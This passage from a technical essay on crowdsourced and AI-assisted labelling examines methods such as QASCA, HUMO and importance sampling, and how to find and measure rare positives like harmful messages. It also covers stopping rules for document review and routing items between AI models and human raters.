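Even so, the film result is puzzling. When there are two possible labels and each rater is equally accurate on both, the expected gain in accuracy from one more label is the rater's accuracy minus the item's current certainty, or zero if that is negative. The most uncertain items therefore come first, whoever the rater is. AskIt! and QASCA should choose rather similar film questions, yet they finished more than ten points apart. Zheng and colleagues don't make clear whether all six systems used the same rater model to turn answers into labels. If they didn't, part of the gap may come from how the systems combined the answers rather than which answers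 they collected.

The random baseline is also weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues don't mention a limit on how many answers each item could receive. Without one, an average of three answers per item leaves about 5% of items with none.

Suppose every rater is right 82% of the time on the film questions and errs independently. The random plan would then score about 87%, close to the measured 86.4%. The ordinary fixed plan, which buys three answers for every question, would score 91.4%, more than any of QASCA's rivals did. Asking until one label leads by two would take 2.8 answers per question on average and score 95.4%. These figures are rough because real questions vary in difficulty, but they show that a requester can't treat the 12-point lead over the baseline as a lead over the fixed plan, which the experiment didn't test.

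### Filtered pairs, common classes and short track records

The product-matching test started from 1,180,452 possible pairs. Raters saw only 2,000 of them, or 0.17%, chosen because their descriptions had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7, meaning that at least 70% of the words in either description appeared in both. This is a sensible way to save money, but the F-score then covers only the pairs that passed the filter. Suppose precision and recall are both 86% on those pairs, and the filter had discarded a fifth of all true matches. Recall over the whole collection would then be 69% and F1 would be 76%, and choosing different items from the 2,000 could not recover the discarded matches.

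The tests also provide little evidence about rare classes. Zheng and colleagues give the number of positives only for an additional task, in which raters saw 500 company logos and named the country where each company was founded. The target class was the United States, with 128 positives, or 26%. QASCA reached an F1 of 90% after an average of two answers per logo, but no other system was tested on this task. None of the experiments examines a class at 1% prevalence.

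Prevalence matters here because QASCA has to estimate each rater's error rates as it goes. Each system averaged about 30 answers per rater. When a quarter of the items are positive, 30 answers include about seven or eight positives. At 1% prevalence, about three-quarters of raters would see no positives in 30 random items, so QASCA would have no data on how often they miss one. Rough estimates of the error rates may still be good enough for assigning work, as Tarable and colleagues found, but the posteriors also depend on them.

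When positives are rare, a requester could better estimate each rater's miss rate by giving every rater some items with known labels, including enough positives. Otherwise, it seems safer to estimate one miss rate for all raters until each has a longer record.

### Averaging over answers and counting them

*Crowdsourced Truth Discovery* is the most direct later comparison. It asks raters to choose between the conflicting values that websites give for a fact, such as a celebrity's birthplace. Its measure, the expected accuracy increase, changes QASCA's calculation by averaging over the rater's possible answers and accounting for how many sources and raters have already given a value.

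The second change uses a running average. When an item's evidence has total weight D, one more answer can raise the leading value's probability by at most (1 − its current probability)/(D + 1). If that probability is 60%, it can rise by at most 10 percentage points when D = 3 and by at most one point when D = 39. QASCA would predict the same change in both cases. The limit also saves time, because the program can skip any item whose maximum gain is below the gains it has already found.

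The paper compared the methods on 6,005 celebrities' birthplaces and the locations of 785 World Heritage sites. Ten simulated raters, each right about 75% of the time, answered five questions per round for 50 rounds. With the same program combining the evidence each time, the final accuracy was:

| Method of choosing items | Birthplaces | Heritage sites |
|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty | 91.09% | 88.84% |
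| QASCA | 95.00% | 89.99% |
| Expected accuracy increase | 96.01% | 93.04% |

QASCA beat uncertainty by 3.9 and 1.2 points, far less than its lead over AskIt! in the original experiments. The result also depended on how the program combined the evidence. The paper tested QASCA and uncertainty with five ways of combining it on each of the two collections, and uncertainty was ahead in four of the ten comparisons. On heritage sites, one combining method reached 85.07% with uncertainty and only 71.36% with QASCA. A selection method that relies on estimated improvements can do worse than a cruder one when the probabilities behind those estimates are poor.

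QASCA overestimated its improvement in every round, as expected from the winner's curse. Its average error was 0.28 percentage points on birthplaces and 2.66 on heritage sites, compared with 0.08 and 0.26 for the new measure. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so part of the overestimate may come from ignoring the number of existing answers. The new measure covers only accuracy.

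The paper claims to have cut crowdsourcing costs by 66% and 74%, but these figures don't isolate the saving from choosing items better. They come from comparing the new measure, paired with a new way of combining evidence, with the best rival pairing. The two tests with human raters, one with ten raters and the other with 20 on Mechanical Turk, have the same problem. The complete new system won, but nobody tested QASCA with the new way of combining evidence.

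*CrowdOTA* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes software that lets requesters use seven assignment rules, including QASCA, CDAS and AskIt!, without writing code. It reports no comparison between the rules. One of them, CrowdDQS, scores an item by the potential gain if the rater gives the answer currently believed to be true. QASCA uses a random answer instead, so CrowdDQS removes that source of noise, but its estimate of the gain is still optimistic.

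Yu and colleagues describe CDAS as choosing the items with the lowest confidence, but the version Zheng and colleagues tested chose at random among unfinished items. So a requester who selects "CDAS" in the newer program shouldn't expect the scores in the table above.

### Matching raters to items

QASCA chooses items for a rater, but it assumes that the rater's error rates are the same on every item. If the metric is accuracy and each rater's error rate is the same for both labels, a good rater and a mediocre one should therefore get the same items in the same order, although the good rater's answers are more valuable.

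Matching items to raters starts to matter when raters make different kinds of error. Suppose rater A never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of positives, while rater B never misses a positive but wrongly flags 40% of negatives. One item has a 20% chance of being positive and another has an 80% chance. A's judgement raises expected accuracy by 0.12 on the first item and by nothing on the second, and the reverse is true for B. A confusion matrix for each rater captures this difference, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

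Raters may also know more about some subjects than others. iCrowd, another of the rules in *CrowdOTA*, estimates a rater's accuracy on each item from their previous answers, using a graph that links the items. It gives each item to the rater with the highest estimated accuracy on it. This could help if, say, some raters understand a particular dialect or type of fraud, but iCrowd needs enough answers on related items to distinguish expertise from luck.

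Shan, Mamoulis and colleagues (2018), in *T-Crowd*, consider tables in which each row is an item and each column is a fact about it, such as a celebrity's nationality or age. Their model gives each rater one overall quality and each row and column a difficulty. *T-Crowd* (2017), a fuller version of the work, uses this model to choose cells for a rater by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. The choice also takes into account the rater's previous answers in the same row. Someone who has mistaken one actor for another will probably get the nationality wrong too, so their time is better spent on a different row.

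The 2018 paper tests only how well its model infers the true values. With five answers per cell, the model's error rate on facts about celebrities was 4.41%, compared with 4.60% for CRH, an earlier method for mixed data, and 5.73% for majority voting. With four answers per cell on restaurant reviews, the error rate was 18.55%, compared with 19.05% for the best competing method. These small improvements come from better modelling of difficulty, and they don't show whether choosing cells by row would beat QASCA. Information gain also ignores the metric, so it has the same weakness for F-scores as mutual information.

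In Liao and colleagues' logs from a professional platform, disagreement with the majority seemed to depend heavily on both the rater and the item. In the larger dataset, the odds of disagreement were up to 54 times as high for the worst raters and about 20 times as high for the hardest images. Disagreement was also higher at the start and end of a long shift, although this effect disappeared in the smaller dataset after controlling for differences between raters and images. QASCA's rater model accounts for differences between raters, but not for item difficulty or time within a shift.

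### Cancelling judgements instead of choosing them

Many annotation companies assign work at random and may not want to rebuild their systems. Liao and colleagues' method, which cancels judgements likely to end up in the minority, can be added to any assignment plan. It never cancels the first answer on an item or the work of a rater with no earlier answers.

The number of labels that change depends on how many judgements the requester cancels. One version of the paper reports a less favourable trade-off than the figures quoted earlier. It also compares the method with a simpler rule that makes no predictions and cancels every further judgement by a known rater on an item that already has an answer. This rule cancels fewer judgements when updates are less frequent, because it takes longer to register that an item has been answered.

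| Method | Judgements cancelled | Majority labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, cautious | 22.4% | 99.1% |
| Prediction, moderate | 39.5% | 97.5% |
| Prediction, aggressive | 60.9% | 96.4% |
| No prediction, updated every 4 hours | 37.1% | 97.6% |
| No prediction, updated every hour | 68.7% | 96.5% |

When pruning is aggressive, the rule without predictions cancels more work and changes slightly fewer labels. Most of the saving therefore comes from the platform having bought far more answers than it needed for easy images, and a requester could get much of it by buying fewer. The predictions seem more useful for cautious pruning. With no updates, the simpler rule cancelled only 11.7% of judgements and left 99.3% of labels unchanged.

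Cancelling likely dissent also conflicts with the reason for asking several people. An answer that could overturn the current label is useful under QASCA but counts as waste under this method. In the dark-joke example, one dissenting answer was the only evidence that a message was a real threat and not a joke. A program trained to agree with the majority would tend to cancel the judgement of anyone who regularly distinguished threats from jokes. The method suits images whose majority label is reliable, but a requester looking for mistakes that most raters share should not use it.

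## Finding rare positives and measuring what was missed

None of the experiments with QASCA covered a class at 1% prevalence. We can see what changes at that prevalence by returning to the earlier collection of 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. We now assume that raters flag 90% of harmful messages (their sensitivity) and clear 95% of harmless ones (their specificity).

### Second looks at flagged items

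One rater per message takes 10,000 judgements and flags 90 harmful messages along with 495 harmless ones. Only 15% of the 585 flagged messages are harmful, so F1 is 0.26.

The requester can then send only the flagged messages to a second rater and return those that both raters flag. If the raters err independently, this removes 470 of the 495 false alarms and loses nine harmful messages. The second pass takes 585 more judgements and raises F1 to 0.79.

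| Plan | Judgements | Harmful messages returned | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look at everything | 10,000 | 90 | 495 | 0.26 |
| Second look at flagged messages | 10,585 | 81 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Second look at everything | 20,000 | 81 | 25 | 0.79 |
| As row 2, then a third look at messages flagged twice, and a fourth where the third rater disagrees | 10,722 | 80 | 2 | 0.88 |

Having a second rater check every message produces the same list as having them check only the flagged messages, but takes almost twice the total labelling effort. A message that one rater clears and another flags has a 1.9% chance of being harmful, far below the 39% cut-off. A message that the first rater cleared needs three flags in a row before it is worth returning.

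The number of judgements needed to recover a missed message therefore depends on whether it was ever flagged. Nine harmful messages were flagged once and then cleared. Asking for up to two more judgements on every message with that history would recover about seven of the nine for 511 judgements, or about 70 per recovered message. Ten other harmful messages were never flagged. Recovering seven of those would take about 9,900 judgements, or about 1,360 each. Even perfect checking of the flagged messages can't raise F1 above 0.95 unless some of those ten are found.

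This depends on the second rater making different mistakes from the first. If half of the 495 false alarms are jokes that every rater takes for threats, the second look leaves 254 false alarms instead of 25, and F1 reaches only 0.37.

### Estimating how often raters miss

The figure of ten hidden messages comes from the assumed sensitivity of 90%. A requester has to estimate that figure, and random items provide very little evidence about it. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the number of random labels needed to estimate a classifier's recall. A rater's sensitivity is the same quantity, so the formula applies to raters too:

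labels needed = recall × (1 − recall) / (prevalence × standard error²)

If a rater's sensitivity is 90%, estimating it with a standard error of five percentage points requires the rater to judge 36 positives. At 1% prevalence, each rater must judge 3,600 random messages with known labels to see that many. At a prevalence of one in a million, each must judge 36 million. Estimating specificity equally well takes only 19 negatives, which a rater will have judged almost immediately.

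With less data, it is hard to tell a good rater from a mediocre one. A rater who judges 500 messages sees about five harmful ones. A rater with 90% sensitivity catches all five 59% of the time, and a rater with 80% sensitivity does so 33% of the time.

The number of flagged messages is also a poor guide to how many positives were missed. If sensitivity were 70%, the first pass would miss 30 positives instead of ten, but it would still flag 565 messages on average, compared with 585. Chance alone moves that count by about 22, and a change of 0.2 percentage points in specificity would move it by about as much.

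Second looks provide better evidence because a second rater checks the first rater's finds. But this check covers only positives that at least one rater recognised. If some harmful messages use slang that no rater knows, they never get a second look, and the estimated sensitivity will be too high. Test items with known labels have the same weakness when they come from the positives that were easiest to find.

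### Searching for positives

Finding one positive by labelling random items takes about 1/prevalence judgements, which is 100 at 1% prevalence and 10,000 at 0.01%. A person with a search engine can often find positives with less effort by searching for them. Attenberg and Provost (2010), in *Why label when you can search?*, compared these two uses of human time. Their application was advertising, where brands want to keep their adverts off pages with hate speech or pornography.

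The working paper that preceded it, *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), puts the prevalence of such categories between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million. Active learning fails at these rates because it uses the current model to choose which items to label. A model trained on hardly any positives can't identify the informative items, so the method keeps selecting negatives, and whole varieties of the rare class never enter the training data.

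Attenberg and Provost compared two forms of active learning with "guided learning", in which people supply examples of each class in a chosen proportion, here half positive and half negative. On six text collections with 20 to 200 negatives per positive, guided learning improved the classifier much faster. They conclude that the main difficulty in such collections is finding any positives, and that examples near the classifier's boundary matter much less.

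However, these experiments simulated search by drawing random positives from a pool that was already labelled. Real searchers find what their queries describe, so they would probably turn up many similar, obvious cases. Attenberg and Provost raise the same problem with keyword filters, which make positives more common but favour particular kinds. The experiments also supplied each class in equal proportion without any effort to find them, so the result is an upper estimate of what search can do for a given number of examples.

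At 1% prevalence, search is the faster way to find positives as long as finding one takes less time than judging 100 messages, or about 17 minutes at ten seconds per judgement. Search can be slow. In *Efficient Test Collection Construction via Active Learning*, Rahman, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) cite a budget of about four assessor hours per topic for searching and judging when NIST, the US standards institute, created topics for testing search engines. Attenberg and Provost found that mixing search with active learning could beat either alone when the two take similar amounts of time to find a positive, and they preferred a mixture in their own commercial system.

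Some classes may hardly occur in the collection. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) describes this for word meanings, where a dictionary lists senses that almost never appear in modern text and omits others that do appear. A requester with many harm categories should therefore limit the search for each one.

Search is best used at the start of labelling a fixed collection. A few dozen positives found this way can train a classifier, which then ranks the remaining messages so that raters see the most likely positives first. This is Lewis and Gale's relevance sampling, which lawyers reviewing documents call continuous active learning. Rahman and colleagues note that earlier work on legal review found it more effective than uncertainty sampling for finding as many relevant documents as possible, and they suspect this is because relevant documents are rare.

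A serious limitation of search is that finding 40 positives gives no estimate of how many remain, because nobody knows how likely a searcher was to find any given message. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* simulated people labelling text from scratch and found that adding search gave the classifier positives without harming its performance on new text. The simulations also showed that the sampling strategies that improve a classifier fastest can bias the estimate of how good it is.

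### What a clean random check proves

After the first pass, 9,415 messages are unflagged and about ten of them are harmful. If a labeller who never makes a mistake checks a random 500 of the unflagged messages, there is a 58% chance that they will find no harmful ones.

When a random sample of n items contains no positives, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a sample of 500 messages, this is 0.6%, or as many as 57 harmful messages among the 9,415. Recall for the first pass could then be as low as 90 out of 147, or 0.61. The second look lost nine more harmful messages, so recall after it could be as low as 0.55.

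The requester couldn't detect this from their own calculations. Suppose 47 extra harmful messages use slang that no rater recognises. The raters' answers look the same as before, so F-score* is still 0.79, but the true F1 is 0.64. The requester therefore needs a separate budget for measurement, with items sampled with known probabilities and judged by someone who doesn't share the ordinary raters' blind spots.

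Estimating the number of hidden positives by random sampling, with a standard error of five, would take about 2,700 judgements, more than four times as many as the second looks.

### Sampling by score and reweighting

A requester can get more from each check through importance sampling, which means sampling suspicious items more often and then correcting for it. The correction weights each checked item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item twice as likely to be checked counts half as much.

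Suppose a classifier picks out 400 of the unflagged messages as riskier, and these contain eight of the ten hidden positives. The trusted labeller checks 200 of the 400 and 300 of the other 9,015. Each checked message counts as two in the risky group and 30 in the other group. On average, the labeller finds four positives in the risky group, which count as eight. The standard error of the estimated total is about 8, compared with 13 for a plain random check of 500.

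The result is still rather unstable because the large group is checked only lightly. Checking has about a 7% chance of finding a positive there, and a single one adds 30 to the estimate. But leaving the group out would miss all its positives.

The same idea works for the F-score. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) describes a method by Sawade and colleagues that estimates it from a weighted sample:

estimated F = Σ w × returned × positive / Σ w × (α × returned + (1 − α) × positive)

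Here "returned" and "positive" are each 1 or 0 for a checked item, and w is its weight. The best chance of selection for each item is the one that minimises the variance of this estimate. For an item with posterior p, it is proportional to:

- √(p(1 − F)² + (1 − p)α²F²) if the requester returned the item
- (1 − α)F√p if the requester left it out

The square root matters in a rare class. An unflagged message is about 700 times less likely to be harmful than one flagged twice, but the formula makes it only about 20 times less likely to be checked. In the running example, with α = 0.5 and the list from the second look, a budget of 500 checks would be split like this:

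| Group | Messages | Random checks | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged twice (returned) | 106 | 5 | 81 |
| Flagged once, then cleared | 479 | 24 | 74 |
| Never flagged | 9,415 | 471 | 345 |

The standard error of the estimated F1 is 0.14 with random checks and 0.08 with the best split. Random sampling would need about 1,700 checks to reach 0.08.

As *Low-Shot Validation* points out, the formula requires the F-score that the requester is trying to measure. Marchant and Rubinstein deal with this by working in batches. Their program starts with a rough guess, checks a few items, updates the probabilities and the estimated score, and recalculates the chances of selection for the next batch. Each item keeps the weight that applied when it was drawn. They prove that the estimate converges on the true value, and in six of seven tests the method did at least as well as four alternatives.

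*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017), which applies importance sampling to record matching, warns that a bad split can give a less accurate estimate than random checks. If the requester in the example put 95% of the checks into the two flagged groups, the standard error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.14 from random checks. This mistake is easy to make because people naturally want to check where they expect to find something. A sensible precaution is to give every item a minimum chance of selection.

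Drawing items one after another is also somewhat wasteful, since the same item can come up twice. Poisson sampling avoids this by deciding separately and at random whether to include each item. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) reports that Poisson sampling outperforms importance sampling in theory and in experiments, and that a sample designed for F1 can be reused to estimate precision and recall.

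### Measuring prevalence at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that user reports miss many harms, partly because people don't report content they were looking for. Pinterest instead estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule, so content with more views counts for more.

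The chance of selecting an item is proportional to

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from an existing safety model, and ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the sample. The small constant ε keeps low-scoring items in the running. The estimate then divides by each item's chance of selection:

prevalence = Σ (views × label / chance) / Σ (views / chance)

Because of this division, a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Pinterest can therefore change its safety model and still compare its estimates from month to month.

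Using the risk scores raised the share of positives in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Precision doesn't necessarily improve by the same factors. For a rare class, if the scores are calibrated probabilities, weighting by roughly their square root (γ = 0.5) gives the lowest variance. A higher γ finds more positives but can increase the variance. Dobi and colleagues show narrower confidence intervals with γ = 1 in a simulation, but the simulated risk scores were rather good, averaging 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for everything else. They keep the real prevalence figures confidential.

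Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy area, to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. An AI model supplies the labels, and people check a random subsample. Most requesters could not come close to paying people to label that many items.

Labelling errors then become the main problem. If the labeller's error rates are known, the requester can correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

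prevalence = (share labelled positive − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the running example, raters flag 5.85% of messages and have a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 1%. If the requester instead believes the false-alarm rate is 4.5%, the result is 1.6%, and at 5.5% it is 0.4%. When a class is rarer than the labeller's false alarms, the correction is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,900 known negatives.

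Pinterest leaves the correction out of its main figure and monitors the error rates separately. Extra labels don't reduce the variation caused by unclear rules, borderline cases and shifts in the mix of content, which Dobi and colleagues say is larger from day to day than sampling variation in many policy areas.

### Combining model labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a model's labels without estimating its error rates. A model makes a prediction for every item, and people label a random sample. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the correction item by item. Added up over a collection, it gives:

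estimated positives = Σ predictions for all items + Σ (human label − prediction) / chance of selection, over the human-labelled items

Suppose a model's probabilities of harm for the 9,415 unflagged messages add up to 40. A trusted labeller checks a random 500, for which the probabilities add up to 2.1, and finds one harmful message. The model overestimated by 1.1 in the sample. Each sampled message represents about 18.8 unflagged messages, so we subtract 1.1 × 18.8, or about 20.7, from 40 and estimate that about 19 unflagged messages are harmful.

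The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the second sum removes the model's bias. The model's quality affects only the noise. If its predictions are close to the human labels, the differences are small and a small sample is enough.

When a class is rare, a model that seems good can make the noise worse. Suppose a model flags 90% of the harmful messages among the 9,415 and 2% of the harmless ones, and the requester uses its yes-or-no labels as predictions. It will flag about 197 messages, of which nine are harmful. In the human-labelled sample, most differences between the model's labels and the human ones will be the model's false alarms, and the standard error will be more than four times what it would be without the model.

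The requester can limit the damage by multiplying the predictions by a factor below 1 in both sums. The best factor here is about 0.05, and even then the model reduces the variance by only 4%. Calibrated probabilities are safer because a message with a 5% chance of being harmful contributes 0.05 to the sum instead of 1, and the differences can't vary more than the human labels do.

Wang and Li compared using a model's probabilities with using its yes-or-no labels. Three language models labelled news sentences, social media comments and protest reports. Wang and Li then combined the results with a few hundred human labels to estimate regression coefficients, such as how the share of hate speech differs between platforms. Keeping the probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8%.

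The problem just described also appeared in the hate speech data. Using 300 human labels and no model gave an error of 5.23 percentage points. Directly adding the models' yes-or-no labels raised the error to between 5.67 and 6.25, and using their probabilities instead brought it below 5.23 for only one of the three models. A related method, design-based supervised learning, first uses the human labels to learn how much to rely on the model. With probabilities, it reduced the error to between 4.66 and 4.81 for all three models. The study concerned regression coefficients, so it doesn't directly show how well these methods estimate recall.

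People can also give some items a higher chance of being checked than others, as in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, because the formula allows for unequal chances.

The model that was nearly useless for measurement would be excellent for finding positives. If the trusted labeller checked all 197 messages that it flagged, they would find nine of the ten hidden positives. With the 90 that the raters had already found, recall would be 0.99. But only 303 of the 500 checks would then be left for the other 9,218 messages. Even if those checks found no harmful messages, there could still be 91 among the 9,218, so the requester could claim with 95% confidence only that recall was at least 0.52, down from 0.61. Because finding positives uses up checks needed to measure recall, the two tasks should have separate budgets.

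### Fixing the targets instead of the budget

So far the requester has tried to get the best score from a fixed budget. HUMO, the system presented in *Enabling Quality Control for Entity Resolution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017), instead takes minimum levels of precision and recall and looks for the least human work that will meet them. If precision and recall are both at least 0.9, F1 is too.

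HUMO starts from a machine score for each item, such as the similarity of two product records that may describe the same product. It splits the scores into three bands, labels everything in the top band positive and everything in the bottom band negative, and leaves the middle band for people to judge. Widening the middle band improves quality but requires more human labelling.

The difficulty is knowing how many errors the outer bands contain. HUMO's basic method assumes that items with higher scores are more likely to be positive, which Chen, Chen and colleagues call monotonicity. It works as follows:

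1. Start with a narrow middle band and have people label it.
2. Extend the band upwards and downwards, one slice at a time.
3. Treat the share of positives in the lowest slice as the maximum for everything below it, and the share in the highest slice as the minimum for everything above it.
4. Fix each edge once these limits guarantee the corresponding target.

For recall, the guarantee is

recall ≥ (positives in the middle band + minimum positives in the top band) / (the same + maximum positives in the bottom band)

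This is cautious because the rate of positives usually keeps falling well below the lowest slice. A second method fits a smooth curve to the share of positives at each score, using human-labelled samples from across the whole range. A hybrid uses whichever method gives the tighter limits.

The tests used two collections of record pairs and took their true labels as the human answers. There were 100,077 pairs of publication records, of which 5.3% matched, and 313,040 pairs of product records, of which 0.35% matched. With both targets at 0.9, the hybrid needed people to judge about 7% of the publication pairs and 12% of the product pairs. Average recall was 0.94 and average precision 0.95 for publications, compared with 0.93 and above 0.99 for products.

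The percentages understate how much labelling the second result took. Labelling twelve per cent of the product pairs meant making about 37,000 judgements to find roughly 1,000 matches. An earlier active-learning method that guarantees only precision used about 600 judgements on the same pairs, but its recall was 0.12. Most of HUMO's extra judgements went into finding matches whose records didn't look alike.

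The guarantee fails if a higher score doesn't mean a higher chance of being positive. In artificial data with very irregular match rates, the basic and hybrid methods missed the precision target, though the sampling method met it. In a search for harmful messages, coded threats could easily break this assumption, because people write them to score low.

HUMO also assumes that people make no mistakes in the middle band. Chen, Chen and colleagues say that the method can allow for human error but can't do better than the people it relies on. If raters with 90% sensitivity judge each message once, they will miss some positives in the middle band, and a recall target of 0.9 becomes very hard to meet. The targets also cover only the pairs that passed an initial similarity filter, as in the tests of QASCA.

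### Choosing the riskiest items within a band

HUMO treats all pairs with similar scores alike, whereas *r-HUMO* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) chooses individual pairs for people to label. As they label, the program learns which features, such as particular words, tend to accompany machine errors. It sends people the riskiest remaining pairs and moves on to the next slice of scores when too few errors turn up in the current one.

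The savings look large or small depending on what is counted. Both systems first have people label a sample of nearly 5% of all pairs to estimate the match rates. Hou and colleagues leave that sample out of their main comparison. The last column below puts it back, for targets of 0.9:

| Collection | Sampled pairs | Further pairs, HUMO | Further pairs, r-HUMO | Saving on further pairs | Saving on all human work |
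|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 4,930 | 1,255 | 538 | 57% | 12% |
| Products | 15,460 | 13,495 | 10,662 | 21% | 10% |
| Songs | 14,380 | 75,698 | 74,156 | 2% | 2% |

On the publication records, people made about nine times as many judgements to measure match rates as to resolve the doubtful pairs that r-HUMO chose. Measuring match rates also limited the savings. When Hou and colleagues gave both systems the exact match rates, r-HUMO saved 65%, 68% and 73% of the further pairs. Better estimates of how many positives lie in the outer bands would therefore help more than better ways of choosing doubtful items.

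r-HUMO met both targets in at least 90% of runs on every collection, as promised. It usually exceeded them by a comfortable margin, which is another sign of money spent on uncertainty about the outer bands.

### When to stop reviewing

Lawyers and medical researchers face a similar problem when they must find nearly every relevant document in a large collection. Software ranks the documents, and reviewers work down the list until a stopping rule indicates that they have probably reached the required recall.

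*Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2023) builds on a method that fits a curve to the rate at which relevant documents appear. The rate falls as reviewers move down a good ranking, and extending the curve gives an estimate of how many relevant documents remain. The original method is limited because it uses only the documents already reviewed. The paper adds a classifier trained on those documents and uses its predictions for the rest to help fit the curve.

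They compared the rule with earlier ones on 290,099 emails and 34 topics, using the same ranking for each. The target was a recall of 0.9:

| Stopping rule | Average recall | Topics that reached the target | Share of emails reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve and classifier | 0.999 | 100% | 2.8% |
| Curve only | 1.000 | 100% | 5.9% |
| Target | 0.900 | 71% | 6.9% |
| SCAL | 0.903 | 65% | 14.4% |
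| AutoStop | 0.953 | 94% | 76.6% |
| SD-sampling | 0.936 | 79% | 77.9% |

Average recall is a misleading way to judge these rules. SCAL's average was almost exactly on target, but its recall fell short on a third of the topics. Someone with a legal duty to find the documents has only one topic to search, so the share of topics that reached the target is more relevant.

The winning rule reviews 2.5% of the emails before its first decision and another 2.5% before each later one, so its average of 2.8% implies that it stopped at the first opportunity on about 30 of the 34 topics. By then the ranking had already brought up nearly every relevant email, and an ideal rule would have stopped at about 0.5%. The result is therefore due in large part to the ranking, and this collection hardly tested whether the rule can tell when to stop. Three sets of medical reviews were a harder test. On those, the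 rule examined 14% to 22% of the documents, compared with 28% to 29% for the curve alone, and still reached the target on every topic.

When positives are rare, the classifier can predict too few of them, which makes labelling stop too early. This happened on a collection of 685,592 emails from the energy company Enron, with a version that didn't adjust for the imbalance between the classes. Recall was 0.79, and every topic missed the target of 0.9. With the adjustment, recall was 0.97 and every topic reached the target.

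A stopping rule like this relies on a model's estimate of what remains, so it has the same weakness as an expected F-score. Documents that neither the ranking nor the classifier recognises as relevant don't affect the curve. A random audit of the unreviewed items is the remedy, but it takes far more labelling than the rule itself. In the running example, suppose the requester has found 99 harmful messages and 9,218 remain unchecked. To claim a recall of at least 0.9 with 95% confidence, they would need a trusted labeller to check a random sample of about 2,500 and find no harmful messages. Even if only one harmful message is left, the audit has a 27% chance of finding it, and the requester would then need a larger sample to make the same claim.

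## Dividing labels between people and AI models

At Pinterest, an AI model labels every sampled item and people check only some of them. Other requesters can now do the same, because an AI model can label a whole collection for very little money. They then have to decide which items to spend the human budget on.

### Sending items where people do better

A human label helps only if it is more likely to be correct than the model's, so the items on which the model has the lowest confidence are not always the best ones to send to people. If the model's confidence in a label is 60% and people get such items right 60% of the time, a human label gains nothing on average. If the model's confidence is 85% and people are right 99% of the time, a human label adds 0.14 correct labels on average.

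The requester should therefore send an item for human labelling when they expect the answer to raise the metric by more than it costs. This is the same calculation as the value of a label, except that the starting probability comes from a model and people's skill may vary with the kind of item.

Suppose the best attainable F1 is 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.4. One more harmful message on the list adds 1 to the numerator of the F-score and 0.5 to the denominator, which is worth 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A false alarm adds 0.5 to the denominator alone, which costs 0.4. Raters catch 90% of ordinary harmful messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. On messages in unfamiliar slang, they catch 50% and wrongly flag 20%. If the human label replaces the model's, the gains are:

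| Message | Model's probability of harm | Gain from the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.204 |
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| Slang | 0.40 | 0.072 |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | −0.016 |

The slang message is exactly at the cut-off, but sending it gains less than sending an ordinary message at 0.20. The last row is negative because these raters miss one harmful message in ten, so letting them overrule a model that gives a 90% probability of harm makes the result slightly worse. Combining the model's and raters' answers with Bayes' rule avoids this. A "harmless" answer from the raters would lower the probability to 0.49, and the message would stay on the list.

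Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, apply half of this rule at the online retailer Wayfair, estimating where the AI model will fail but assuming that human reviewers are always right. The task is to decide, using 11 rules, whether a photo can be a product's main image. The model answers either directly or after writing out its reasoning, which costs more. A small program, trained on 6,550 examples with human labels, estimates each method's chance of being right and the chance that both are wrong. It sends a photo to a person if both methods seem likely to fail or if neither has a high enough chance of success. Otherwise, it uses written reasoning only when the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra cost.

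On 1,405 test photos, judged against human labels, the direct version was right 68.0% of the time and the reasoning version 69.3%. Choosing between them without human help gave 69.5%. Sending 21.7% of the photos to people raised accuracy to 82.8%, but Lyu and colleagues counted every reviewed photo as correct. Under the same assumption, sending a random 21.7% to people and using the reasoning version for the rest would have given about 76%, so selecting which photos to send added about seven points.

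A simpler router, using only the models' reported confidence, reached 82.0% accuracy with 20.0% of photos sent to people. The more elaborate estimates therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy, but they saved 66% of the reasoning cost, compared with 55% for the simpler router. The real difference is probably larger, because the simpler router needs the reasoning version's confidence and so has to run that version on every photo.

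### Two cut-offs and a limit on errors

A requester can also set a maximum error rate, rather than a human budget, and look for the cheapest way to stay below it, much as HUMO does with precision and recall. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with three sources of labels: a fast AI model, a slower one that reasons at length, and human experts. Each item gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. Items below a lower cut-off keep the fast model's label, items between the two cut-offs go to the slower model, and the rest go to experts.

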